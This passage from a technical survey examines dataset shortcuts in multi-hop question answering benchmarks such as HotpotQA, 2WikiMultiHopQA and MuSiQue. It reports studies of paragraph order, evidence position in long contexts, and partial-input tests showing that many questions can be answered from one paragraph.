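|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 0.432 | 0.660 | 0.472 |
| In the middle | 0.254 | 0.259 | 0.499 |
| At the end | 0.224 | 0.229 | 0.440 |
| Spread evenly | 0.354 | 0.497 | 0.497 |

On the two datasets built from Wikipedia introductions, the retriever trained on early evidence did far better than the others. On SciFact, the position of the evidence made little difference, and the retriever trained on evenly spread evidence beat the one trained on early evidence. Someone choosing between these two retrievers by HotpotQA score would pick the one that favors early evidence, which is the wrong choice for searching scientific abstracts.

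## The order of the paragraphs

First-sentence bias concerns where the evidence sits inside a paragraph, but the order of the paragraphs in a context can also affect a score, in two ways. If the gold paragraphs tend to appear in certain places, a system can find them by position, without reading the text. Even when position gives no clue, a model can connect two facts when their paragraphs come in one order and miss the connection when the order is reversed. Shuffling the paragraphs removes the positional clue from the standard benchmarks, but it does not make models read equally well in every order.

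### Why an index is no help in the standard datasets

Yang et al. and Ho et al. shuffled all ten paragraphs. If they had put the gold paragraphs first, a selector could have got a perfect score by taking the top paragraphs.

After a random shuffle, the two gold paragraphs are equally likely to be in any of the 45 possible pairs of positions. A rule that always picks the same pair, such as paragraphs 1 and 2, finds both gold paragraphs for one question in 45. The table gives the chance level for a rule that picks as many fixed positions as there are gold paragraphs.

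| Context | Share of gold paragraphs found | Questions with all of them found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gold among 10 | 20% | 1 in 45 (2.2%) |
| 4 gold among 10 | 40% | 1 in 210 (0.5%) |
| 2 gold among 20 | 10% | 1 in 190 (0.5%) |

The second row applies to the bridge-comparison questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA. They make up about a fifth of the dataset, so any given position holds a gold paragraph for about 24% of all its questions, not 20%. Comparing that figure with 20% would wrongly suggest that a paragraph's position is a clue to whether it is gold.

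The order of the gold paragraphs relative to one another could also be a shortcut. In chain order, the paragraph for the first hop comes before the one for the second, as when the film *Kiss and Tell* comes before Shirley Temple. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, checked this for MuSiQue, whose questions have two to four hops and come with up to 20 paragraphs. For each of the 19,938 training questions, they calculated the rank correlation between the gold paragraphs' order in the file and chain order, which is 1 if the two agree and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.0013. If every question had two hops, this would mean that 50.07% of them were in chain order. Random shuffling alone could easily produce an average several times as far from zero.

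This correlation covers only the order of the gold paragraphs among themselves. It would also be close to zero if all the gold paragraphs stood at the top of the context in random order. A new dataset therefore needs both checks, and neither requires a model:

1. For every training question, record the number of paragraphs and the indices of the gold ones.
2. For each index, calculate how often the paragraph there is gold, and compare this with the number of gold paragraphs divided by the number of paragraphs. Do this separately for each question type and context length.
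3. Take the indices with the highest shares and apply them as a fixed rule to the development questions.
4. Compare the result with chance, allowing for random variation. On HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions, a fixed pair should be right about 165 times, and a count below 140 or above 190 would be suspicious.
5. For two-hop questions with a known chain, count how often the first-hop paragraph comes first. The share should be close to 50%.

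The third step uses separate questions because the best index in any file will, by luck, look slightly better than chance. If a dataset fails, reshuffling the paragraphs fixes the file, but scores from the old file remain suspect.

### How pipelines bring the order back

The shuffle protects only systems that read the context as the dataset provides it. Many pipelines retrieve their own paragraphs or reorder them, so the order in which the reader model receives the text may carry information again.

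One way this happens is through the training of retrievers. A system that searches in steps finds one paragraph, adds it to the question and searches again. To train it, developers need to know which gold paragraph to look for first, and HotpotQA doesn't label this. They often work it out with a rule of thumb. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021), in *Baleen*, a paper on a multi-hop retrieval system, describe a version that works for any number of hops:

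1. If only one gold paragraph contains the wording of the answer, it goes last.
2. Of the others, the paragraph whose title best matches the wording of the question goes first.
3. The text of that paragraph is then added to the question, and the program looks for the next matching title.
4. If no title matches, the program tries each remaining paragraph and keeps the choice that leads to the most matches later.

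In the *Kiss and Tell* example, only the paragraph on Temple contains "Chief of Protocol", so that paragraph goes last. The rule works because HotpotQA's bridge questions are built from hyperlinked paragraphs, so one paragraph usually mentions the subject of the next, often by its title.

Khattab and colleagues used this rule mainly for comparison. In their own method, the retriever determines the order. At each hop, they train it on all the remaining gold paragraphs, then treat its highest-ranked ones as the right ones for that hop. They tested both methods on HoVer, a set of claims that each take two to four Wikipedia articles to check. The table shows the share of supported claims for which the top 100 paragraphs included every gold one.

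| Order used in training | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and title rule | 97.1 | 88.3 | 65.6 | 84.8 |
| Order found by the retriever | 97.7 | 93.1 | 85.1 | 92.2 |

The rule lowers scores very little with two hops but by 19.5 points with four. Only its title steps applied to HoVer, because HoVer's claims have no short answers. The program uses the rule only to prepare training data, so the rule doesn't leak the answer at test time. But a retriever trained this way learns to move from one title to the next. That pattern fits HotpotQA, where all questions have two hops, so a high score there is weak evidence that the retriever would work on documents that don't name one another.

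The other way is through the text that the reader receives. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Reranking for Multi-hop QA via Language Model Prompting*, present PromptRank, which ranks paths of two paragraphs. It starts with a keyword search, keeps the best paragraphs and follows their hyperlinks to a second one. A language model then scores each path by how probable the question is as a continuation of the text:

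- score(path) = P(question | path)

The reader takes the 100 best paths one at a time and extracts an answer from each. The system chooses among these answers using a weighted sum of the path's score and the reader's confidence. The two paragraphs in a path are always in link order rather than shuffled, and for a bridge question the answer will often be in the second. A reader trained on such paths could learn to look there first, much as Ko and colleagues' readers learned to look in the first sentence. Khalifa and colleagues did not test their reader for this.

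They tested whether the ranking depends on paragraph order by reversing the paragraphs in every path for 2,000 HotpotQA training questions and ranking the paths again. The table shows how often both gold paragraphs were among the top two or top ten, for two sizes of the language model T5.

| Model | Order | Top 2 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | Link order | 44.9 | 66.9 |
| T5-Large | Reversed | 44.5 | 67.7 |
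| T5-XL | Link order | 44.6 | 67.9 |
| T5-XL | Reversed | 45.7 | 69.0 |

The largest change is 1.1 points, or 22 questions, and the reversed order did better in three of the four comparisons. The ranker still used the two paragraphs together. In another test on 4,000 questions, T5-Large ranked both gold paragraphs in its top two for 46.9% of questions when it scored whole paths, but for only 22.8% when it scored each paragraph separately. One likely reason the order matters so little is that T5 processes its whole input in both directions before it produces any text, which most current language models don't do.

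### Chain order and the reading of left-to-right models

Most large language models process text from left to right and can use only the words before a given word when they process it, a restriction known as the causal mask. If the paragraph on Shirley Temple comes before the paragraph on *Kiss and Tell*, the model has already processed Temple's paragraph when it reaches the text that identifies her as the person in question. It can still connect the two paragraphs when it writes the answer, but it can't process Temple's paragraph again using that information.

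Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters on the 2,417 answerable development questions of MuSiQue. They arranged the gold paragraphs of each question in chain order ("forward"), in the reverse order ("backward") and as in the original file, with the same distractors. They ran eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, in four ways. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step first, or answered after fine-tuning on MuSiQue's training questions. In the fourth version, also fine-tuned, the team changed the mask so that all words of the context could use one another. With c as the length of the context, the word at position i can use the word at position j under these conditions:

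- ordinary mask: j ≤ i
- changed mask: j ≤ i, or both i ≤ c and j ≤ c

The table shows the accuracy in forward order minus the accuracy in backward order, in points.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, changed mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | -0.8 | -0.6 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | -1.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
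| Qwen2.5 14B | -0.4 | -0.5 | 2.7 | -0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | -1.7 | -0.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -1.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Without fine-tuning, when answering directly, four of the eight models did better in forward order and four in backward order. After fine-tuning, all eight did better in forward order. The training paragraphs were in no regular order, so the models can't have learned this from their order. Fine-tuning also made the models much better at the task (Qwen2.5 7B rose from 28.59 to 58.05 in the original order), so it may have taught them to link the paragraphs as they read, which is easier when the first hop comes first.

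Changing the mask cut the average gap from 4.3 points to 1.6 and usually raised accuracy, which supports this explanation. But the mask can't be the only cause. Flan-T5, a family of instruction-trained T5 models that read the context in both directions, also did better in forward order, by 4.6 points with 3 billion parameters and 3.7 points with 11 billion, without training on MuSiQue. The related T0 models have the same design but showed no such preference. Huang and colleagues point out that T0's training data are a subset of Flan-T5's and conclude that the preference comes from the data.

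Forward order follows the chain, but it also puts the paragraph with the answer after all the other gold paragraphs, so a model that processes late paragraphs better would gain from it too. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The results for 2WikiMultiHopQA are less consistent. Huang and colleagues tested the models they had fine-tuned on MuSiQue on 5,234 compositional and 1,549 inference questions. On the inference questions, such as those about someone's grandfather, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.19 in forward order and 27.25 in backward order, a relative drop of 30%. This is the largest effect of chain order in the study. On the compositional questions, Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning scored higher in backward order (55.00) than in forward order (48.41). So order can also affect models without fine-tuning, and forward order does not always give the higher score.

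Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of distance between gold paragraphs. They kept the gold paragraphs in chain order, with the last one at the end of the context, and placed zero to five distractors between each neighboring pair. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B without fine-tuning generally fell as the distance grew, and fine-tuned models were less affected. But with the last gold paragraph fixed at the end, adding distractors also moved the earlier ones toward the middle or start of the context, so either the distance or the new positions could explain the drop.

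### Every order of the gold paragraphs

In *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of paragraph order without distractors. They sampled 200 two-hop, 200 three-hop and 200 four-hop questions from MuSiQue's validation set and gave four models only the gold paragraphs, in every possible order (2, 6 and 24 orders, respectively). For each question, they ranked the orders by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, then compared the F1 of the best and worst orders. The gap grew with the number of hops. It was at least 10 points for every model and reached 26 points.

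These gaps are much larger than the ones Huang and colleagues found, but they measure something else. The best order here is whichever one happened to suit the model on that question. It need not be the chain order, and nobody could choose it in practice because finding it requires the correct answer. Picking the best and worst of several attempts also produces a gap when the differences are pure noise, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. If each order added random noise of the same size to a score, the expected distance between the highest and lowest would be about 1.1 standard deviations for 2 orders, 2.5 for 6 and 3.9 for 24. Some of the growth from two hops to four therefore comes from the method. The experiment still shows that the same model, with the same facts and no distractors, often succeeds or fails depending on the order alone.

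As a simple remedy, Yu and colleagues propose giving the model the whole context more than once. If the paragraphs come in the order B, A and the useful order is A, B, the repeated context B, A, B, A contains A followed by B. In general, k copies are enough for k gold paragraphs, because the model can take the first one it needs from the first copy, the second from the second, and so on. Since the number of hops is usually unknown, they fixed the number of copies at two or three. The table shows the F1 of two of their five models, this time with distractors.

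| Model and questions | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA comparison | 49.31 | 46.93 | 50.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA bridge | 61.19 | 66.82 | 70.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA bridge-comparison | 34.86 | 65.11 | 68.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA comparison | 66.92 | 64.72 | 66.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA bridge | 68.66 | 72.67 | 74.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA bridge-comparison | 60.96 | 66.96 | 68.84 |

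For these two models, repetition raised scores on bridge questions, whose facts form a chain, but hardly changed them on HotpotQA's comparison questions, whose two facts have no chain order. This fits the idea that order was the problem. But repetition also lets the model reread every paragraph after seeing all the others, which could help for reasons unrelated to order. Two weaker models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, gained 8 and 15 points even on HotpotQA's comparison questions with three copies.

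Yu and colleagues used a synthetic task, which leaves less room for other explanations. They described ten lists of three numbers by stating, from the front of each list to its end, which number comes immediately before which. They then gave the last number of a list and asked for the first, so the model had to follow the statements backward. The five models' accuracy was between 0% and 60% when the context appeared once, and repeating the context raised it by 30 to 70 percentage points.

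### Evidence in three regions of a long context

Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text ("lost in the middle"). A multi-hop question depends on at least two passages, and a model can overlook any of them. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to separate the effect of where these passages appear from the effect of how far apart they are. Each context has 18 documents, with six each in the beginning, middle and end regions. Two of the documents are gold, and the other 16 are distractors in a fixed order.

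In the first test, both gold documents are in the same region. One is in the region's first place, and the other follows one to five places later. In the second test, they are in different regions but at the same place within each, for example in places 1 and 7 of the context. The main data are 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. The researchers ran five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and measured EM on MuSiQue.

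On MuSiQue, the distance between the gold documents within a region made little difference. Scores varied by 1.87 points on average within a region and by 8.31 points between regions. Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.67 with both gold documents at the beginning, 28.15 with both in the middle and 27.61 with both at the end. For Ministral-8B, the position of the evidence mattered more than the presence of distractors. It scored 37.40 with the gold documents alone, 29.71 with them at the beginning of the full context and 18.67 with them in the middle.

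Zhang and colleagues call their main finding the weakest link effect. When the two gold documents are in different regions, the score falls most of the way from that of the better region to that of the worse one. With one document at the beginning and one in the middle, Ministral-8B scored 21.54, below the 24.19 average of its scores with both at the beginning and both in the middle. The effect can be stronger on three-hop questions. Ministral-8B scored 20.87 with all three gold documents at the beginning and 9.64 with all three at the end. It also scored 9.64 with two at the beginning and one at the end.

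Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 2WikiMultiHopQA and report the same pattern, but judging by their figures, three regions seem too coarse for this dataset. The table shows EM on the compositional questions. In the middle columns, one gold document is in the beginning region and one is in the middle region, at the positions given.

| Model | Both at the beginning | Places 1 and 7 | Places 4 and 10 | Places 6 and 12 | Both in the middle |
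|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.56 | 33.67 | 27.15 | 24.58 | 24.83 |
| Ministral-8B | 39.65 | 37.09 | 29.68 | 28.12 | 28.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.25 | 25.92 | 17.13 | 15.98 | 16.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.58 | 40.37 | 35.83 | 34.64 | 34.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.84 | 37.73 | 32.81 | 30.61 | 31.00 |

With the gold documents in positions 1 and 7, every model scored within three points of its result with both at the beginning, although the second document was in the weaker region. With the documents in positions 6 and 12, every model's score fell back to the level of the middle region. When both documents were at the beginning, one of them was always first in the context. The benefit on this dataset may therefore have come from having a gold document at the front, and one was nearly enough. This is hard to reconcile with the weakest-link rule, under which the least visible document determines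 the score. On MuSiQue, Zhang and colleagues found that position within a region hardly mattered, so the rule describes that dataset better.

To find out why models fail when the evidence is badly placed, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that named the two gold documents and told the model to rely on them. On MuSiQue this raised scores by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the gold documents were at the end, and by 1.7 to 7.3 points when they were at the beginning. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from failing to find the evidence, and less from failing to combine it once found. They note that the gain is an upper limit, because the instruction also cuts the search from 18 documents to two.

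Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without extended reasoning, largely escaped the effect when it reasoned at length before answering. It then roughly matched the score it got from the gold documents alone, though the paper's appendix reports some loss to distractors on MuSiQue. Position still mattered somewhat, since the model gained more from the instruction when the evidence was in the middle (5.3 points) than at the beginning (2.6). Reasoning also produced about six times as much output. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and the one of that size, Qwen2.5-32B, did not use extended reasoning and showed the same weaknesses as the small ones. These experiments don't show how much position matters for the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

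The two studies also conflict on where to put the evidence. Huang and colleagues recommend the end of the context, while Zhang and colleagues found that the beginning worked best on MuSiQue. The prompts may explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues put the question after the documents and Zhang and colleagues put it before them. In both cases, the best place for the evidence was next to the question. Neither team checked this explanation by moving the question.

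### A score from a single ordering

Most papers report a score for one ordering of each context, usually the one in the dataset's file. This affects average scores less than the gaps above suggest, because the file has a different random order for every question, so good and bad placements largely cancel out. In Huang and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.19 on the compositional questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA in the original order and 42.14 on average over ten new shuffles. On the smaller set of inference questions, the scores were 13.82 and 14.96.

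Individual answers are less stable than the average suggests. Huang and colleagues shuffled each MuSiQue context 20 times and, for each question, ranked the shuffles by the largest share of attention that the model gave to any one document while writing its answer. Answers from the top-ranked shuffles were almost twice as accurate as those from the bottom-ranked ones. Keeping only the top-ranked answer raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, with no change to the model or the documents. A model that answers a question correctly in the file's order may therefore miss it in many others.

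The larger risk is in comparing systems that read the paragraphs in different orders. On the inference questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with the changed mask beat the ordinary fine-tuned version by 7.7 points when both read the original order. The ordinary version scored 39.19 in forward order, and the changed-mask version scored 39.12 in backward order. A paper that tested the ordinary version on ranked paths and the changed-mask version on an unfavorable order would have found almost no difference between them. Similarly, a retrieval method that happens to return its paragraphs in a favorable order can look better than its choice of paragraphs justifies.

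A few more runs can measure the effect of order. The reader gets the same paragraphs in the pipeline's order and in several random orders, and the difference in score is due to the order. For questions with a known chain, giving the model the paragraphs in chain order and in reverse shows whether it depends on the direction. A paper that reports only one score should at least state the paragraph order and whether the question came before or after the paragraphs.

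A model's accuracy can depend on paragraph order without its score being inflated. If the model does better when the paragraphs follow the reasoning chain because it uses the first to interpret the second, it is doing what the benchmark was meant to test, though less reliably than it should. A model whose accuracy doesn't change with order might combine the facts equally well in any order, or it might answer from one paragraph alone. Reordering the paragraphs can't distinguish these cases, so a test that gives the model only part of the evidence is needed.

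## Answering from a single paragraph or sentence

A partial-input test withholds some of the input a question should require and measures how much of the score remains. In multi-hop question answering, researchers have withheld one gold paragraph, all sentences but one, all the paragraphs, or the question itself. If a system still scores well, the benchmark does not force it to combine facts. The method comes from research on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, where some models did well after seeing only the second sentence.

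### A reader that sees one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a reader for HotpotQA that cannot connect paragraphs. It works in four steps:

1. BERT reads the question with one paragraph i and produces four scores: y_span(i), y_yes(i), y_no(i) and y_empty(i). The first three stand for an answer that is a phrase in the paragraph, "yes" or "no". The fourth stands for no answer.
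2. A separate part of the model picks the most probable answer phrase in the paragraph.
3. After doing this for all ten paragraphs, the reader chooses the one with the lowest "empty" score, j = argmin y_empty(i).
4. It outputs the phrase from paragraph j, "yes" or "no", depending on which of the other three scores is highest.

In training, the target for y_empty is 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for the others. The reader therefore learns to recognize paragraphs that look like they answer the question, but it gets no information about how two paragraphs are linked.

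In the distractor setting, this reader scored an answer F1 of 67.08 on the development set. The best multi-hop system Min and colleagues list from the March 2019 leaderboard scored 69.76 on the hidden test set, and the 2018 baseline scored 58.99. BERT, which was new at the time, explains part of the result, but DFGN, which combines BERT with a graph of the entities in the paragraphs, scored only 68.49.

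### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues also tested graduate students in language processing on 200 bridge questions from the development set. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that does not contain the answer, and scored 82.06. With 200 questions and different people in each group, some of this small gap could be chance.

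To find out why one paragraph was enough, the team classified 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
| Weak distractors | 35 | The government post of the actress in *Kiss and Tell* |
| Redundant evidence | 26 | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
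| Single-hop question | 8 | The release date of an album by the band Poison |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer label | 4 | |

In the first example, the context mentions several universities, so the reader has to find out which one employed Hefferline. In the third, the reader can ignore the shipbuilding because Kaiser Ventures has only one founder. Questions with redundant evidence and single-hop questions need only one paragraph, whatever the distractors are. Together they make up 34 of the 100 questions, compared with the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated from their own sample. This difference is too large to be due to chance alone, even with samples of only 100. The two teams may have counted redundant evidence differently.

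The people who saw nine paragraphs scored 82.06, although only 69 of the 100 questions were solvable from one paragraph. They probably got some of the others right by choosing between two or three plausible candidates, or by already knowing the answer. Min and colleagues note that a single-hop model could gain from guessing in the same way.

Questions in the largest group, weak distractors, can mostly be answered by entity-type matching, in which the reader works out what type of entity the question asks for and picks the only one in the context. Among the ten paragraphs for the *Kiss and Tell* question, only one actress has a government position, so a reader can answer without using the film.

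Another HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. The intended reasoning goes from the paragraph on the reserve, which mentions bonobos, to the paragraph on the bonobo, which gives the old name "pygmy chimpanzee". The other eight paragraphs describe places, including a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe and several islets near Saint-Barthélemy, so the bonobo paragraph is the only one of the ten about an animal.

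This happens because the distractors were chosen by word overlap, and all eight contain the words "Réserve naturelle". The question does not name the bonobo, so nothing in it would lead the search to paragraphs about other apes. The distractors therefore compete with the first-hop paragraph but not with the second, which contains the answer.

Min and colleagues then cut each question to its first five words, starting from the question word. The *Kiss and Tell* question becomes "What government position was held", and the bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". The single-paragraph reader still had an F1 of 52.13, about 15 points lower than on the full questions. The few words that give the answer's type were evidently enough to answer many of the questions.

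### Comparison questions

For comparison questions, the team wrote rules that sort them by the operation they require.

| Category | Example | Share | F1 of the single-paragraph reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" | 45% | 54.46 |
| Depends on the facts | "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" | 36% | 56.16 |
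| Needs one paragraph | "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" | 17% | 70.54 |

The rules could not classify the remaining 2%. In the second category, one paragraph is enough only if it contains certain facts. For example, if *Hot Rod* were not a magazine, the answer would be "no" whatever the other paragraph said. In the third, knowing where Roth came from is enough to work out the answer, wherever that was. The second category also includes questions that normally need both paragraphs, such as whether two companies are in the same state, so the share that needs both is probably higher than 45%.

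Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so scores of 54 and 56 are close to chance. HotpotQA's comparison questions are therefore much harder to answer from a single paragraph than its bridge questions. But moving the first sentence hurt performance most on comparison questions, so a benchmark can block single-paragraph answering for a question type and still leave it open to first-sentence bias, or the reverse.

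### Harder distractors and retraining

If weak distractors cause the problem, better ones should fix it. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 opening paragraphs for each question by TF-IDF, as Yang and colleagues had done, and kept as distractors the eight that their trained single-paragraph reader rated most likely to contain the answer. Only 9.82% of these adversarial distractors were also in the original set. In a second version, they first restricted the 50 paragraphs to those whose subject was of the same type, such as a person, as the subject of a gold paragraph.

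| Test distractors | Trained on original distractors | Trained on adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors cut the score by 20 points, and retraining restored 13 of them. The retrained reader still saw one paragraph at a time, so retraining could have helped very little if the new distractors had made the second paragraph necessary. Most of the initial drop therefore came from switching to distractors chosen to fool that particular reader, not from the questions becoming multi-hop. The remaining loss of 7 points better measures the effect of the new distractors. The retrained reader also did about equally well on all three test sets, so it had probably not just learned to recognize the new distractors.

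Adding distractor paragraphs whose subjects are of the same type as the answer paragraph's subject may not stop a model from finding the answer by its type. Eight more paragraphs about actresses would not make the *Kiss and Tell* question harder unless some of those actresses had also held a government post.

More distractors did not solve the problem either. With 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, the single-paragraph reader had an F1 of 39.12. Adding the two gold paragraphs raised it to 53.12, so the reader could find many answers among 500 distractors when the right paragraph was present. Its low score in the full-wiki setting, about 38, came largely from the search, which could not find the bonobo paragraph from a question that does not mention bonobos. For comparison, the multi-hop system Cognitive Graph reached 48.87 in that setting.

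### Single sentences, and no text at all

Chen and Durrett (2019) published a stricter version of the test in the same year, in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their models score each sentence of the context separately and have to pick one that contains the answer. The simpler model turns the question and the sentence into vectors and compares them. The stronger one, based on BiDAF, first matches the words of the question with the words of the sentence. Chen and Durrett tested both on HotpotQA, SQuAD and WikiHop, a 2018 dataset that gives an entity, a relation and a list of candidate answers. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen sentence contained the answer.

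| Dataset | Random sentence | Simple model | BiDAF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4 | 45.4 | 57.2 |
| WikiHop | 6.5 | 60.9 | 66.1 |
| SQuAD | 22.1 | 70.0 | 88.0 |

Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half of the questions in both multi-hop datasets don't require multi-hop reasoning. They acknowledge that this estimate is probably too high for HotpotQA, because the model only has to find the sentence containing the answer, and that sentence can contain several plausible answers. One of their example questions asks for the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to. The intended bridge is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence with the answer, Delhi, also mentions "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words.

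In their second test, a model given only the question and the candidate answers chose correctly for 59.70% of WikiHop's development questions. Three published systems that used the documents scored 56.00%, 62.80% and 64.80%. Type matching may also explain this result. For example, in a question about someone's employer, only one candidate, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, was an organization that could employ a person.

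To test whether the list of candidates was the cause, Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine random entities from the paragraphs as wrong options. The model without text scored 68.01%, and two models that read the paragraphs scored 70.01% and 68.75%. Random options are easy to rule out, so a test with carefully chosen options might work better. But the models with text also seem to have learned little from it. When they trained the stronger of these two models to mark answers in the text and used the options only at test time, it scored 76.01%. The same change did not help on WikiHop.

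They advise dataset builders to prefer answers marked in the text, to try the questions without the context, and to run a sentence-by-sentence model before release. Later builders have used partial-input tests to filter out questions. For the benchmark in *Demystifying deep search* (2025), researchers removed each piece of evidence in turn and discarded questions that a language model could still answer.

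### What the other paragraph adds

A single-paragraph score shows how far a system can get without the reasoning chain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, measured how much readers improve when given the full chain. They used HotpotQA's bridge questions without distractors and ordered each chain so that the paragraph containing the answer came last, much as Khattab and colleagues did later. They trained and tested each reader separately on the answer paragraph alone, on both gold paragraphs in chain order, and on both in random order. The table shows answer F1.

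| Reader | Answer paragraph only | Both, random order | Both, chain order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | 70.00 | 69.80 | 70.75 |
| 2018 baseline with co-matching | 70.23 | not tested | 74.26 |
| BERT | 77.86 | 75.27 | 79.15 |
| BERT with co-matching | not tested | not tested | 80.77 |

Including the first paragraph of the chain raised BERT's score by 1.29 points when the paragraphs were in the right order and lowered it by 2.59 points when the order was random. BERT had trouble telling the two paragraphs apart, and in a separate test it identified them correctly in only 87.43% of cases.

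Co-matching compares the answer paragraph word by word with both the question and the first paragraph, then combines the results. With it, the chain raised BERT's score by about 3 points and the baseline's by about 4. The larger model size did not cause this gain, because co-matching did not help the baseline when it received the answer paragraph as both inputs. So the first paragraph contains useful information, but the standard readers of 2019 used little of it.

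These gains probably understate how much the first hop helps in the full task. In the experiment, the reader starts with the answer paragraph, and selecting it this way requires knowing the answer. In the *Kiss and Tell* example, one of the main uses of the film's paragraph is to show that the paragraph on Shirley Temple is the right one. The first hop therefore helps less when the answer paragraph has already been selected.

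Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, separated the two tasks. Their system, Quark, selects its evidence without any link between paragraphs and then reads the selection as a whole:

1. A BERT model scores every sentence in the context. It sees the question and the sentence's own paragraph, but no other paragraph.
2. The highest-scoring sentences, up to the 512 word pieces that BERT can process, go to a reader as one text. The reader also gets the title and first sentence of each paragraph involved.
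3. A second version of the scoring model, which also sees the reader's answer, rates the sentences again, and the best set from two paragraphs becomes the supporting facts.

An average context has about 41 sentences. For 90% of the questions, the five highest-scoring sentences included all the annotated supporting facts. Quark had an answer F1 of 81.21 and a joint F1 of 72.26 on the development set, ahead of every earlier BERT system, including some that use graphs to connect the paragraphs. Groeneveld and colleagues conclude that "retrieval in HotpotQA is not itself a multi-hop problem."

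Quark, which reads the evidence together, scored 14 points higher than the single-paragraph reader of Min and colleagues, but most of that gain came from a larger version of BERT. With a BERT of the same size, Quark was only 2 points ahead, so the benefit of reading the evidence together on HotpotQA in 2020 was small.

The conclusion about retrieval depends on the scoring model. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports how well paragraph scores separate gold paragraphs from distractors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 543 of HotpotQA's bridge questions, scores based on embedding similarity to the question reached 0.927 for the gold paragraph that leads to the bridge entity, but only 0.796 for the one that contains the answer. Quark's scoring model, by contrast, had learned to recognise both kinds of paragraph from tens of thousands of labelled questions. A system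 that relies on similarity alone still has trouble with the second hop, even with HotpotQA's weak distractors.

### The same test on 2WikiMultiHopQA

When Ho and colleagues created 2WikiMultiHopQA in 2020, they trained a single-hop BERT reader on it and on HotpotQA. The reader's F1 was 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA. They took the lower score as a sign that many of the questions in their dataset require multi-hop reasoning.

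The comparison favors the new dataset, because its development and test sets contain only questions that a single-hop model had already failed. A single-hop reader still reached 55.9 on these questions, which is more surprising. One likely reason is that many of them have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed wrong the first time will often guess right the second time.

*MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced the dataset of that name, repeats the test with newer models and the same number of training questions, about 20,000, for each dataset. It includes a reader limited to one paragraph, a model that sees the paragraphs without the question, and a model that sees the question without the paragraphs. The table shows answer F1.

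| Input | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that never saw the question had an answer F1 of 50.1. It identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0, compared with 67.6 on HotpotQA and 0 on MuSiQue. The gold paragraphs in 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA must therefore differ from the distractors in ways that don't depend on the question. Once a model has found the gold paragraphs of a comparison question, the answer is often one of their two titles.

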